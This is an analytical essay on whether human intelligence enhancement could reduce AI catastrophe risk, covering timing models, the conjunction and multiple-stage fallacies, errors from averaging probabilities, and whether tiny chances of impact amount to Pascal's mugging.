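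This evidence supports the advocates' case, with reservations. High scorers also get into better universities and meet better teachers, so their test results may not explain the whole difference. Earning a patent is also very different from having the kind of insight Yudkowsky wants, and the children in the study all had abilities within the natural range.

Choice of career may be a bigger problem. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and noted that almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are doing nothing about the danger of AI. The figure is probably too high, because it assumes a single bell curve with an average of 100 for the whole world, but the true number is still likely to be in the millions. The commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic judgement. Someone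 replied that enhancement could still be very valuable, but that people would also have to learn how to develop other traits, for instance through good parenting.

Suppose one in 10,000 people with an IQ above 145 works on alignment. If a million children averaged 130 after enhancement, about 159,000 would score above 145, and at the same rate 16 would go into alignment. To make much difference, enhancement would have to produce people who are far better at the work or far more likely to choose it. They may be more likely to choose it if the danger becomes more obvious by the time they grow up.

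### AI systems as rivals

By then, machines might also be doing much of the enhanced researchers' work. METR and Cotra's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's work is about AI research in general. But alignment experiments need much the same coding and testing, so alignment researchers with access to these systems presumably get some of the same help. McAleese listed mathematical ability among the things alignment might need, and AI has recently improved very fast at mathematics. His proposal to turn alignment into concrete challenges would suit machines even better than people, since AI does best on tasks whose results are easy to check.

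Enhanced people would keep an advantage over AI where nobody can easily check the answer. METR found that AI still falls short on the most important research contributions, and Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment needs new concepts more than experiments. If AI systems produce thousands of plausible proposals, people who can tell which ones would work will become more valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement for this kind of judgement.

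AI assistance could therefore strengthen or weaken the argument. In the hard-alignment case, ordinary researchers succeed 10 per cent of the time and enhanced ones 40 per cent, a gain of 30 points. If AI did most of the alignment work, ordinary researchers might succeed 30 per cent of the time and enhanced ones 45 per cent, reducing the gain to 15 points. If AI mainly produced convincing errors, ordinary researchers might stay at 10 per cent while enhanced ones spotted the errors and reached 60 per cent, a gain of 50 points.

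Enhanced people would arrive in time mostly in futures where AI progresses slowly or stops, and in those futures the AI systems that could do the same work would be weaker. But even if progress stopped, ordinary researchers could use today's AI to work on alignment for 25 years or more before the first enhanced adults joined them, unless governments also banned the use of existing systems. Advocates therefore have to believe that alignment is too hard for ordinary researchers to solve with today's AI in that time, but that people with 30 to 50 more IQ points could solve it.

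AI would also reduce the harm from enhancement, because a company whose AI systems are capable researchers has less to gain from recruiting enhanced people. If AI halved both the 5 per cent chance that enhancement averts a catastrophe and the 3 per cent chance that it causes one, the net benefit would fall from 2 percentage points to 1. If AI halved only the chance of averting a catastrophe, enhancement would raise the risk by half a percentage point.

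## When does multiplying the steps give a misleading answer?

Many people would find the claim that somebody will solve alignment harder to believe than a story in which governments halt AI development, clinics start offering strong enhancement during the halt, and the enhanced children grow up to solve alignment. But the story cannot be more probable, because it is only one way for the claim to come true. Multiplying the steps guards against that mistake, though it also makes the opposite mistake easier, because anyone can split a plausible outcome into so many steps that it looks almost impossible.

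### Why detailed stories seem likely

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy.

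The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman checked this by asking 119 other people to rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason for that reading, and 82 per cent still rated the longer statement higher. When the question was which statement to bet on to win $10, 56 per cent still picked the longer one. The mistake was less common among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, but 36 per cent of them still made it on the rating scale.

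Professional forecasters did it too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means: multiply n numbers together and take the nth root. One very large estimate distorts a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.)

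Tversky and Kahneman think a cause makes a story especially persuasive. People naturally judge how likely the effect would be if the cause had happened, and that higher figure then raises their estimate of the two together. In one test, 58 per cent of students wrongly thought a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29 per cent made the mistake.

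The enhancement story has the same structure, since the halt gives the children time to grow up. At a 5 per cent yearly hazard, a 45-year halt would give the plan a 90 per cent chance of finishing before AGI if the method exists in 2031. A reader may then feel nearly as confident about the whole story, including the halt. If the chance of such a halt is 5 per cent, the chance that it happens and the plan finishes in time is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent.

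### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president, from an early "free-for-all" through the first state contests to an "endgame" at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance at each stage. Multiplying six chances of 50 per cent gives 1.6 per cent, which he rounded to 2.

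Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". The win alone does not show that 2 per cent was a bad estimate, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's criticism of the method, gives better evidence. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of nomination (0.5 × 0.5), but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put it at 75 per cent. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* says that his nomination was nearly inevitable by early February.

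Yudkowsky's main explanation is that Silver did not imagine how much he would have learned by March. The probability for each stage should assume that Trump has passed all the earlier ones, and a candidate who keeps winning is probably stronger than he first looked. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 95 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that he is a weak one, who passes each with probability 45 per cent. His chance at the first stage is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%, the same as Silver's figure. But each success makes it likelier that he is strong, so his chances at the six stages are 50, 55, 62, 71, 79 and 86 per cent. Their product is 8.1 per cent, about five times Silver's. After four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 68 per cent, whereas Silver's figures give 25 per cent.

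Silver knew about conditional probability, but Arbital suggests that people who only imagine a surprising success revise their opinions much less than they would if they saw it happen.

Yudkowsky also warns that people forget other routes to the same outcome. Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never had to survive the sixth stage. Yudkowsky didn't think this omission mattered much to Silver's forecast, though he had often seen the same mistake spoil other forecasts.

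He also complains that people avoid extreme probabilities. The market's 75 per cent in March was roughly equivalent to an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance at the convention. Without a market to copy, both figures might have sounded overconfident. The proportional error grows with the number of steps. If the right figure for every step is 90 per cent and a cautious forecaster writes 80, five steps give 33 per cent instead of 59, and ten steps give 11 per cent instead of 35. A sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding steps. Arbital adds that people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may be easier to fool this way, because they have learned to distrust long chains of steps.

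Yudkowsky concludes that the whole approach is "a doomed methodology" and that nobody should use it.

### The defence of multiplying

His other example of the fallacy was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman pointed out in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his estimates were conditional. For instance, his probability that the cryonics company would go bankrupt assumed that society had not collapsed. He also thought it unlikely that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, because computers would be very cheap in any future that had reached that stage. He knew of no other route to revival with a serious chance of working. He had no wish to reach a low answer, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

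Kaufman accepts that it is hard to properly imagine a future in which several surprising things have already happened, so forecasts made by multiplying steps deserve less trust. But he thinks they are still better than an overall guess. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase and multiply the shares, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure.

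His shopping example is less reassuring for enhancement, because a business can measure how many people complete each step, but nobody has watched a person with strong enhancement try to solve alignment. Kaufman's stronger point is that the product rule is a theorem, so when multiplying the steps gives a wrong answer, either a probability is wrong or the outcome did not need one of the steps. Guessing the total directly doesn't remove these errors, and it makes them harder to find.

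Kaufman asked for more examples of the method working or failing. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist's entry in an AI forecasting contest, offers some evidence from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. They estimated the chance that AGI, if built, would get out of control and cause a catastrophe, and also the chance of each of six steps closely based on Carlsmith's premises. Their average overall estimate was 23.2 per cent, and the product of their average answers for the steps was 18.7 per cent. For the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 per cent. Splitting the question lowered the answer by about a fifth to a quarter, much less than in Silver's forecast. However, the same people answered both kinds of question and may have tried to make their answers agree.

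Lists of alternatives can mislead in the other direction. If a plan has ten independent ways to fail, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening, it fails 65 per cent of the time. If each chance is really 5 per cent, it fails only 40 per cent of the time. Anyone who wants a plan to look hopeless can keep adding ways for it to fail, each with a modest probability that nobody will bother to dispute. Such lists are still useful, because Tversky and Kahneman say that people who think in stories underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. But the probabilities have to be right, and the calculation has to allow correctly for overlap between the ways to fail.

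Benson-Tilsen's two essays list many ways enhancement could help and many ways it could harm. Suppose enhanced people could avert a catastrophe by any of five routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 41 per cent. If they all work or fail together, because each depends on whether enhanced people take the danger seriously, the chance is still 10 per cent. The chance of at least one harm depends in the same way on whether the harms are independent.

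### Steps that depend on each other

Silver's stages all depended on Trump's strength, so treating them as separate made the product too low. Some parts of the enhancement argument have links of the same kind. The guess of 30 per cent for Method came from multiplying 80, 60, 70 and 90 per cent for better polygenic scores, safe cell biology, accurate predictions and legal permission. Suppose that somebody chose those four figures by thinking about each step alone, and that they are averages over two equally likely futures:

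| | Better scores | Safe cell biology | Accurate predictions | Legal somewhere | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology advances quickly | 95% | 90% | 85% | 95% | 69% |
| Biotechnology advances slowly | 65% | 30% | 55% | 85% | 9% |
| Average | 80% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 39% |

The chance that all four steps succeed is 39 per cent, because success at one suggests biotechnology is advancing quickly, which makes the others more likely. Method and Effect are probably linked too. The techniques most likely to satisfy the Method factor easily are those that can add far more than 30 points, and people who gained that much would be more likely to solve alignment.

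Other links make the product too high. Earlier, for instance, ignoring the link between Default and Timing gave 3 per cent when the answer was 1 per cent. A successful method might also leave less time for the rest of the plan. *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes the possibility that governments would hurry to build AGI if a rival country had enhancement and refused to share it, but Benson-Tilsen's timing model treats AGI's arrival as independent of enhancement.

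Yudkowsky's criticism is mostly about chains whose steps tend to succeed together, so it does not show that the product for enhancement is too low. Accounting for the dependence among the steps within Method raises the estimate, but accounting for the dependence between Default and Timing lowers it. The second effect may well be larger, since it involves the dates that forecasters disagree about most.

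This product can also be too high because forecasters are reluctant to use extreme figures. At a 20 per cent hazard, the plan has about a 0.009 per cent chance of finishing before AGI if the method exists in 2031. A forecaster who thinks no figure below 1 per cent can be justified will overstate Timing about a hundredfold.

### Steps the outcome may not need

The chain counts every cause of delay under Timing. A critic might instead list "governments halt AI" as a required step, but AI could also be delayed because research is slow.

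The chain could still leave out ways that enhancement helps besides solving alignment. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen says that enhancement would make AGI less desirable and harder to justify in public. Brilliant people would already be producing cures, so a company with other motives could no longer use them as a justification. A richer society could spend more on monitoring AI research, and its government would be better able to regulate and negotiate treaties. He also suspects that very clever children without clever friends grow attached to ambitious projects they can pursue alone, including AI. If there were many more very clever children, they might learn to work with other people instead. He calls this idea quite speculative.

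Most of these effects need large numbers of enhanced adults, who would arrive too late if the people needed to solve alignment did. The effect on gifted children could begin at school age. A weaker motive to build AGI, because smarter humans are on the way, is the only route that does not depend on the Timing factor at all, and Benson-Tilsen doubts it would do much. A sceptic would add that companies want AGI because they expect it to be cheaper than people, to work without sleep and to arrive sooner.

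The route could still matter a great deal to someone who expects AGI soon. If the main plan has a 0.009 per cent chance of finishing in time, even a 0.1 per cent chance that the prospect of enhancement leads to a permanent halt is about ten times as large. But the same prospect could also set off a rush among AI companies, so a forecast that includes only the halt is still incomplete. Nobody seems to have estimated these two possibilities, and if AGI is close, the overall effect may be good or bad depending on them.

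### Why averaging first goes wrong

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that governments bring in a halt that lasts indefinitely. Under the halt, AGI still has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, compared with 20 per cent without it. How much would it help to have the enhancement method in 5 years rather than 10?

A tempting shortcut is to average the hazards first. The average is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%, and the timing model then gives a reduction in risk of 0.014 percentage points. The correct calculation works out the benefit in each future and averages the benefits:

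| | Probability | Yearly hazard | Reduction in risk | Probability × reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 10% | 2% | 3.9 points | 0.390 points |
| No halt | 90% | 20% | 0.0063 points | 0.006 points |
| Average of the two benefits | | | | 0.40 points |
| Benefit at the average hazard | | 18.2% | | 0.014 points |

The shortcut of averaging the hazards makes the benefit look about 28 times smaller than it is. If AGI had an 18.2 per cent chance of arriving every year, the chance of it not arriving for 45 years would be 0.012 per cent. But in the futures with a halt, which make up a tenth of the total, that chance is 40 per cent. Averaging replaces two very different futures with one that nobody expects, in which AGI nearly always arrives early.

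Using 18.2 per cent for every year resembles Silver's mistake of giving Trump the same chance at every stage, however many he had already passed. If a forecaster hears no news except that AGI has not arrived, she should raise her probability that a halt is in force from 10 to 46 per cent after ten years, and to 87 per cent after twenty. Her estimate of the chance that AGI arrives in the following year falls accordingly.

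The simpler comparison of finishing dates gives nearly the same answer as the full model if it treats each future separately. The plan in *The benefit of intervening sooner* would finish on average in year 45 or year 50. The chance that AGI arrives between those years is 3.9 per cent under a halt and about 0.003 per cent without one, for a weighted average of 0.39 per cent.

Benson-Tilsen's beliefs are split in a similar way, with substantial probability both on AGI within ten years and on AGI taking many decades. Forethought notes that some strategies are particularly valuable only if AGI arrives early, or only if it arrives late. Enhancement is an extreme case, since about 99 per cent of its benefit in the example comes from the futures with a halt. If the hazard without a halt were 30 per cent instead of 20, the benefit would hardly change. If the chance of a halt were 1 per cent instead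 of 10, the benefit would fall to about 0.045 points. For people who expect AGI soon, the argument depends far more on whether a long delay is possible than on how soon AGI would otherwise come.

The other factors need the same treatment. The timing model assumes that AGI is certain to cause a catastrophe if the plan has not finished. Suppose instead that AGI would cause one in 50 per cent of the futures with a halt, because people have had longer to prepare, and in 90 per cent of the others. The average is 86 per cent, and multiplying 0.40 by 0.86 gives 0.34 points. But nearly all the benefit occurs in the futures with a halt, where the figure is 50 per cent, so the correct answer is 0.20 points, and averaging first overstates the benefit of enhancement in this case.

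### When the typical answer is far below the average

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* uses its survey to argue that the danger from AI is probably much lower than most people worried about it think. Its method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans see no sign of alien civilisations when there ought to be many. The essay borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and makes ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but it would not be surprising to find none.

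For AI risk, the essay used 5,000 simulated forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the six answers. The geometric mean of these forecasts was 1.6 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent from multiplying the averages. The risk was below 3 per cent in about half of the forecasts and 50 per cent or more in about 5 per cent of them.

Low answers lower a product more than high answers can raise it. Four steps at 60 per cent and one at 10 per cent give about 1.3 per cent, and a sixth step that is certain leaves that unchanged. Merging the six steps into four removed the most extreme low results but left the geometric mean largely unchanged, so the number of steps made less difference than Yudkowsky's warning might suggest.

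The typical forecast does lie well below the average one, as the essay says, but this does not make 1.6 per cent the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two bags someone draws a ball from. One bag has 1 black ball in 100 and the other has 25 in 100. The chance of drawing a black ball is the ordinary average, 13 per cent, so it would be a mistake to bet using the geometric mean, 5 per cent. The ordinary average of the essay's forecasts should be close to 18.7 per cent, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the probabilities for the steps are picked independently. The essay leaves open whether 1.6 per cent represents fair betting odds.

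Picking each step's probability independently is also the method's weakest point, and the essay acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Suppose an optimist gives two steps 10 per cent each and a pessimist gives them 90 per cent each. Mixing their answers at random gives an average product of 25 per cent. Keeping each person's answers together gives products of 1 per cent and 81 per cent, which average 41 per cent. People who think alignment is hard probably also tend to think a misaligned AI would be hard to contain, so random mixing separates answers that people tend to hold together.

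The halt example is lopsided in the same way as the essay's forecasts. In nine futures out of ten, having the method five years sooner reduces the risk by only 0.0063 points. The tenth future raises the average reduction to 0.40 points, while the geometric mean across all the futures is about 0.012 points. The average is the right figure for the chance that the earlier date prevents a catastrophe, even though the earlier date will most likely make almost no difference.

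The essay recommends spending more to find out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and preparing separately for each. A donor to enhancement would gain a lot from knowing whether a halt is coming, because the benefit is about 600 times larger if it is. But if she waits five years to find out before giving, and the method arrives five years later as a result, she loses the whole 3.9 points in the one future where her donation would have mattered.

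## What does the product come to, and is it Pascalian?

Calculating the full product requires a figure for every factor, and so far only the Timing figure comes from a model. Three invented figures can stand in for the rest: a 25 per cent chance that AGI brings catastrophe, a 50 per cent chance that a method of strong enhancement works, and a 30 per cent chance that enhanced people succeed where everyone else would have failed. The first matches the median answer at the Summit on Existential Security and is two and a half times the median AI researcher's answer. The second is higher than the earlier guess of 30 per cent for a method that works by 2055. The third is close to the Effect figure in the invented case where alignment is hard.

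Benson-Tilsen's timing model in *The benefit of intervening sooner* gives the remaining figure, the reduction in risk from having the method in 5 years rather than 10. That figure covers Timing and the part of Credit that concerns dates. The rest of Credit is the chance that a particular person or laboratory causes the speed-up, which is 1 per cent in the last column of the table. The percentages are running products, so each one includes the factors to its left.

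| Yearly hazard | Timing model's benefit | × 25% that AGI brings catastrophe | × 50% that the method works | × 30% that enhanced people succeed | As odds | Odds for someone with a 1% chance of causing the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.65% | 0.91% | 0.46% | 0.137% | 1 in 730 | 1 in 73,000 |
| 5% | 2.36% | 0.59% | 0.30% | 0.089% | 1 in 1,130 | 1 in 113,000 |
| 10% | 0.43% | 0.11% | 0.054% | 0.016% | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 610,000 |
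| 20% | 0.0063% | 0.0016% | 0.0008% | 0.00024% | 1 in 420,000 | 1 in 42 million |

If eight billion people were alive at the time, a 1 in 113,000 chance of saving them would be worth about 71,000 lives in expectation. Even a 1 in 42 million chance would be worth about 190.

A 1 per cent chance of saving five years is a lot for one person. At a 5 per cent hazard it is worth about as much as bringing the method forward by 16 days for certain, which a good laboratory or a very large donor might manage. Benson-Tilsen's rule of thumb is that each year saved lowers the risk by a third to a half of a percentage point. With the three invented figures, that becomes a chance of between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 5,300 of averting catastrophe for each year saved. His rule fits hazards of about 5 per cent but greatly overstates the benefit at 20 per cent.

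### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the 1 in 1,130 and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Unfavourable value | Result | Favourable value | Result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard | 20% | 1 in 420,000 | 2% | 1 in 680 | 615 |
| Chance that enhanced people succeed | 5% | 1 in 6,800 | 60% | 1 in 560 | 12 |
| Chance that AGI brings catastrophe | 10% | 1 in 2,800 | 90% | 1 in 310 | 9 |
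| Years saved | 1 | 1 in 5,100 | 10 | 1 in 640 | 8 |
| Chance that the method works | 15% | 1 in 3,800 | 80% | 1 in 710 | 5 |
| Years until the method exists, with the speed-up | 25 | 1 in 3,100 | 5 | 1 in 1,130 | 3 |

The hazard matters so much because it applies in every year of a plan that takes decades, but the chances of catastrophe, method and success each multiply the result only once. Setting all three to 1 would raise the product 27-fold, while raising the hazard from 5 to 20 per cent a year would cut it 373-fold.

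Some people hold views that imply an annual hazard of about 20 per cent. In the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant, as his opponent understands him, gives about a 50 per cent chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. That view would imply a constant hazard of about 21 per cent a year for someone who held it at the end of 2026.

A higher hazard also makes the date of the method more important. At 5 per cent, having the method in 25 years rather than 30 is about a third as good as having it in 5 rather than 10. At 20 per cent, it is only about 1/87 as good, and the chance for the whole speed-up falls to 1 in 36 million. Visscher and colleagues estimated roughly 30 years for editing against disease.

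A small chance of a halt makes the probability much higher. In the earlier example, where a 20 per cent hazard came with a 10 per cent chance of an indefinite halt, the whole speed-up has a chance of about 1 in 6,700 instead of 1 in 420,000. With only a 1 per cent chance of such a halt, the figure is still about 1 in 59,000.

Credit can vary more than any of these, because there is no limit to how small one person's share can be. If it takes a billion dollars to save the five years, and each dollar contributes equally, a gift of $10,000 has a Credit of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100. At a 5 per cent hazard, the donor's chance is 1 in 113 million.

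All these figures count only catastrophes averted. Any chance that enhancement causes one would have to come off them.

### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists, because an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite loss. The usual reply to Pascal's wager is that some other possible god might punish the same belief, and one infinite stake is as large as another. Pascal's mugging raises the problem again with finite numbers.

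Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

One standard way of assigning probabilities gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its description is. Because 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, the number of victims grows much faster than the probability shrinks, so under this rule the threat can't be dismissed just because it is extremely improbable. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that followed such a rule exactly, since it would not dismiss the stranger as a person would. He had no solution, but said he would rather question his own understanding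 of rationality than pay.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned this into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger promises to repay double the contents of Pascal's wallet, then ten times when Pascal refuses. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that he would keep this promise. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal rates his chances much lower, because he doubts that the man has so much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the probability that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). Pascal's ten livres are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

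Pascal is safe from the mugger while he gives larger promises lower probabilities. If he gives every promise the same probability, he loses, because the mugger can name a payoff large enough to outweigh it.

If the enhancement argument counts only the people alive when AGI arrives, nobody raises the payoff to offset a low probability. It stays at about eight billion lives, whatever probability the donor gives. The probabilities are also much larger than the mugger's. A chance of 1 in 42 million is more than 200 million times as large as 1 in 10 quadrillion.

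Counting future generations brings the problem closer to real decisions. One blogger takes an estimate that 10^52 happy people could live in the future and reasons that, even if it has only a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20 is worth 10^28 lives. By that arithmetic, almost any action that might conceivably reduce the risk of extinction would be worth more than any ordinary good deed. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) rewrites Bostrom's dialogue using similar reasoning. The mugger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and a tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than to magic.

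The most familiar defence of expected value is that over many trials the average result will almost certainly be close to it. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that this defence fails in some cases. In one example, Satan offers Pascal a bet every fifty years, about 20 million times in all. Each time Pascal loses, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for the next fifty years. If he ever wins, Satan will create so many happy planets that accepting has the higher expected value, even though Pascal will almost certainly never win. Pascal accepts every time, but refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better over the whole billion years, so the long-run argument is a reason to refuse. It gives even less support to a bet on enhancement, which humanity can make only once.

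### Does a high baseline risk answer the charge?

Critics have often called worry about AI catastrophe a case of Pascal's wager or Pascal's mugging. The blogger Ozy Brennan answers in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that the probabilities are far too large for that. Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely human extinction is in the next decade, and they gave figures such as 10, 20, 50 and sometimes 99 per cent. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but still worth acting on. Developers of malaria vaccines, by contrast, would put the chance that their product kills everyone at practically nothing. Someone who forgets which day of the week the library gives away ice cream has a one-in-seven chance of getting some by dropping in, and nobody would call that trip Pascalian. Brennan's own estimate of about 1 per cent is also an ordinary figure, roughly the share of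 Americans in prison or jail.

EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* similarly points out that people sometimes apply the word to anything with high stakes, when it should also require a very small probability.

Brennan is right about the baseline risk, and a 10 per cent risk is a good reason for governments to regulate a technology. But an AI safety worker commenting on the post pointed out that a typical person's influence on that risk might still be vanishingly small. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley 2026) illustrates this with a story. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) At the end of time, God will toss a coin and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley promises to make the coin land heads if his victim hands over a wallet. When the victim says this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger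 replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent.

The reply fails because the victim should care about the chance that handing over the wallet changes where everyone goes, and that chance is minute. The same is true of enhancement. In the first table, the chance that AGI brings catastrophe is 25 per cent in every row, but the chance of changing the outcome, in the last column, ranges from 1 in 73,000 to 1 in 42 million.

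Thornley also rejects the charge against AI safety work. He thinks an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough, because the situation is still unsettled and almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because if each of the four had a 10 per cent chance of persuading the next, the message would get through 1 time in 10,000, and the person at the end would still have to be able to prevent the catastrophe. People who want to speed up AI can also try to influence these leaders through acquaintances.

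One commenter on Thornley's post defended the reply he attacks, arguing that people who say the baseline risk is high are usually discussing what a government or society should do, and that most would agree a government could do a lot about a high risk. Thornley accepted this, and said he had mostly encountered the reply when individuals were worrying about their own careers.

### How small is too small?

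*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, an online post from October 2025, says people have discussed how to respond to Pascal's mugging much more than where it starts. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risks, addresses the second question in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. He thinks a probability of 1 in 100 is definitely not Pascalian and 1 in 10 billion reasonably could be. He proposes 1 in a million as a cautious threshold, above which nobody should worry about being mugged, because people routinely guard against risks that small and think it sensible.

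Lewis's main example is flying. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and such a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off, although any single pilot who skipped the briefing would almost certainly land safely. People admire pilots who prepare and don't think they have been fooled. Lewis also puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and thinks most people are glad that somebody is watching for one.

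Other writers have proposed a threshold below which a decision maker should ignore a probability. According to *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on the philosopher David Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, the Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000 in the eighteenth century, and the mathematician Émile Borel later suggested 1 in a million. Bradley Monton proposed 5 × 10^-16, or 1 in 2 quadrillion. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argues that people who do not ignore very small probabilities will in some situations needlessly end up poor and close to death.

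| Threshold | The whole five-year speed-up is above it at hazards of | Someone with a 1% chance of causing the speed-up is above it at hazards of |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet: about 1 in 100,000 | 3%, 5% and 10% | 3% |
| Borel and Lewis: 1 in a million | 3%, 5%, 10% and 20% | 3%, 5% and 10% |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | all four | all four |

Monton's threshold makes no difference here. Even 1 in 42 million is nearly 50 million times as high as that threshold, so anyone who accepts it can go on multiplying. Condorcet's threshold falls in the middle of the table, between a person's probability of 1 in 73,000 at a 3 per cent hazard and 1 in 113,000 at 5 per cent. Nobody can estimate the factors accurately enough to know whether a real donor's probability is above or below Condorcet's threshold.

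### One person's probability or everyone's?

For someone who expects AGI soon, whether the chance of averting catastrophe exceeds Borel's threshold of 1 in a million depends on who is acting. At a 20 per cent hazard, the whole speed-up has a 1 in 420,000 chance, which is above the threshold. A person with a 1 per cent chance of causing the speed-up has a 1 in 42 million chance, which is below it. If a hundred people were in that position, each could correctly decide that his own effort was negligible, and the field would lose a combined effort that was above the threshold.

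Voting raises the same difficulty. Lewis cites a rough rule that one vote has a k/n chance of deciding an election with n voters, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the election is. With 20 million voters and a k of 5, the chance is 1 in 4 million. Suppose a win for the better party would be worth £100 to each of 40 million residents. The vote then has an expected value of £4 billion divided by 4 million, or £1,000, which is enough to justify an hour's walk to vote. Someone who ignored chances below 1 in a million would stay at home, as would every other voter who followed the same rule.

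Lewis also considers crossing the road without looking, which he estimates adds about 8 in a million to the chance of serious injury each time. That would fall below Condorcet's threshold, but someone who did it once a day for 60 years would have about a 16 per cent chance of being seriously injured. A policy can therefore meet a threshold as a whole even when each of its parts falls below it. Lewis ends by loosening his own rule, so that a probability of at least 1 in a million "on at least one reasonable way to slice it" is enough.

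That way of grouping efforts may be too loose. Anyone could count a useless project as part of everything humanity does about AI, which surely has more than a 1 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe. The grouping is fair only if each member adds to the group's chance, so a person who adds nothing to the speed-up can't rely on the chance that their field will succeed.

A commenter on Thornley's story argued that work on AI is not a mugging because small chances can add up across a group. If a vast number of wallets, each with a tiny chance of changing God's coin, would together make a large difference, then refusing each request separately would send everyone to hell to save some money, so altruists should want everybody to pay. This argument is weaker for enhancement. Voters together certainly decide an election, and careful pedestrians together certainly prevent injuries, but if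 the hazard is 5 per cent, everyone who contributes to the five-year speed-up has a combined chance of about 1 in 1,130 of averting a catastrophe. Most of the time the group will have achieved nothing, because AGI either arrived too early for their plan or never became dangerous.

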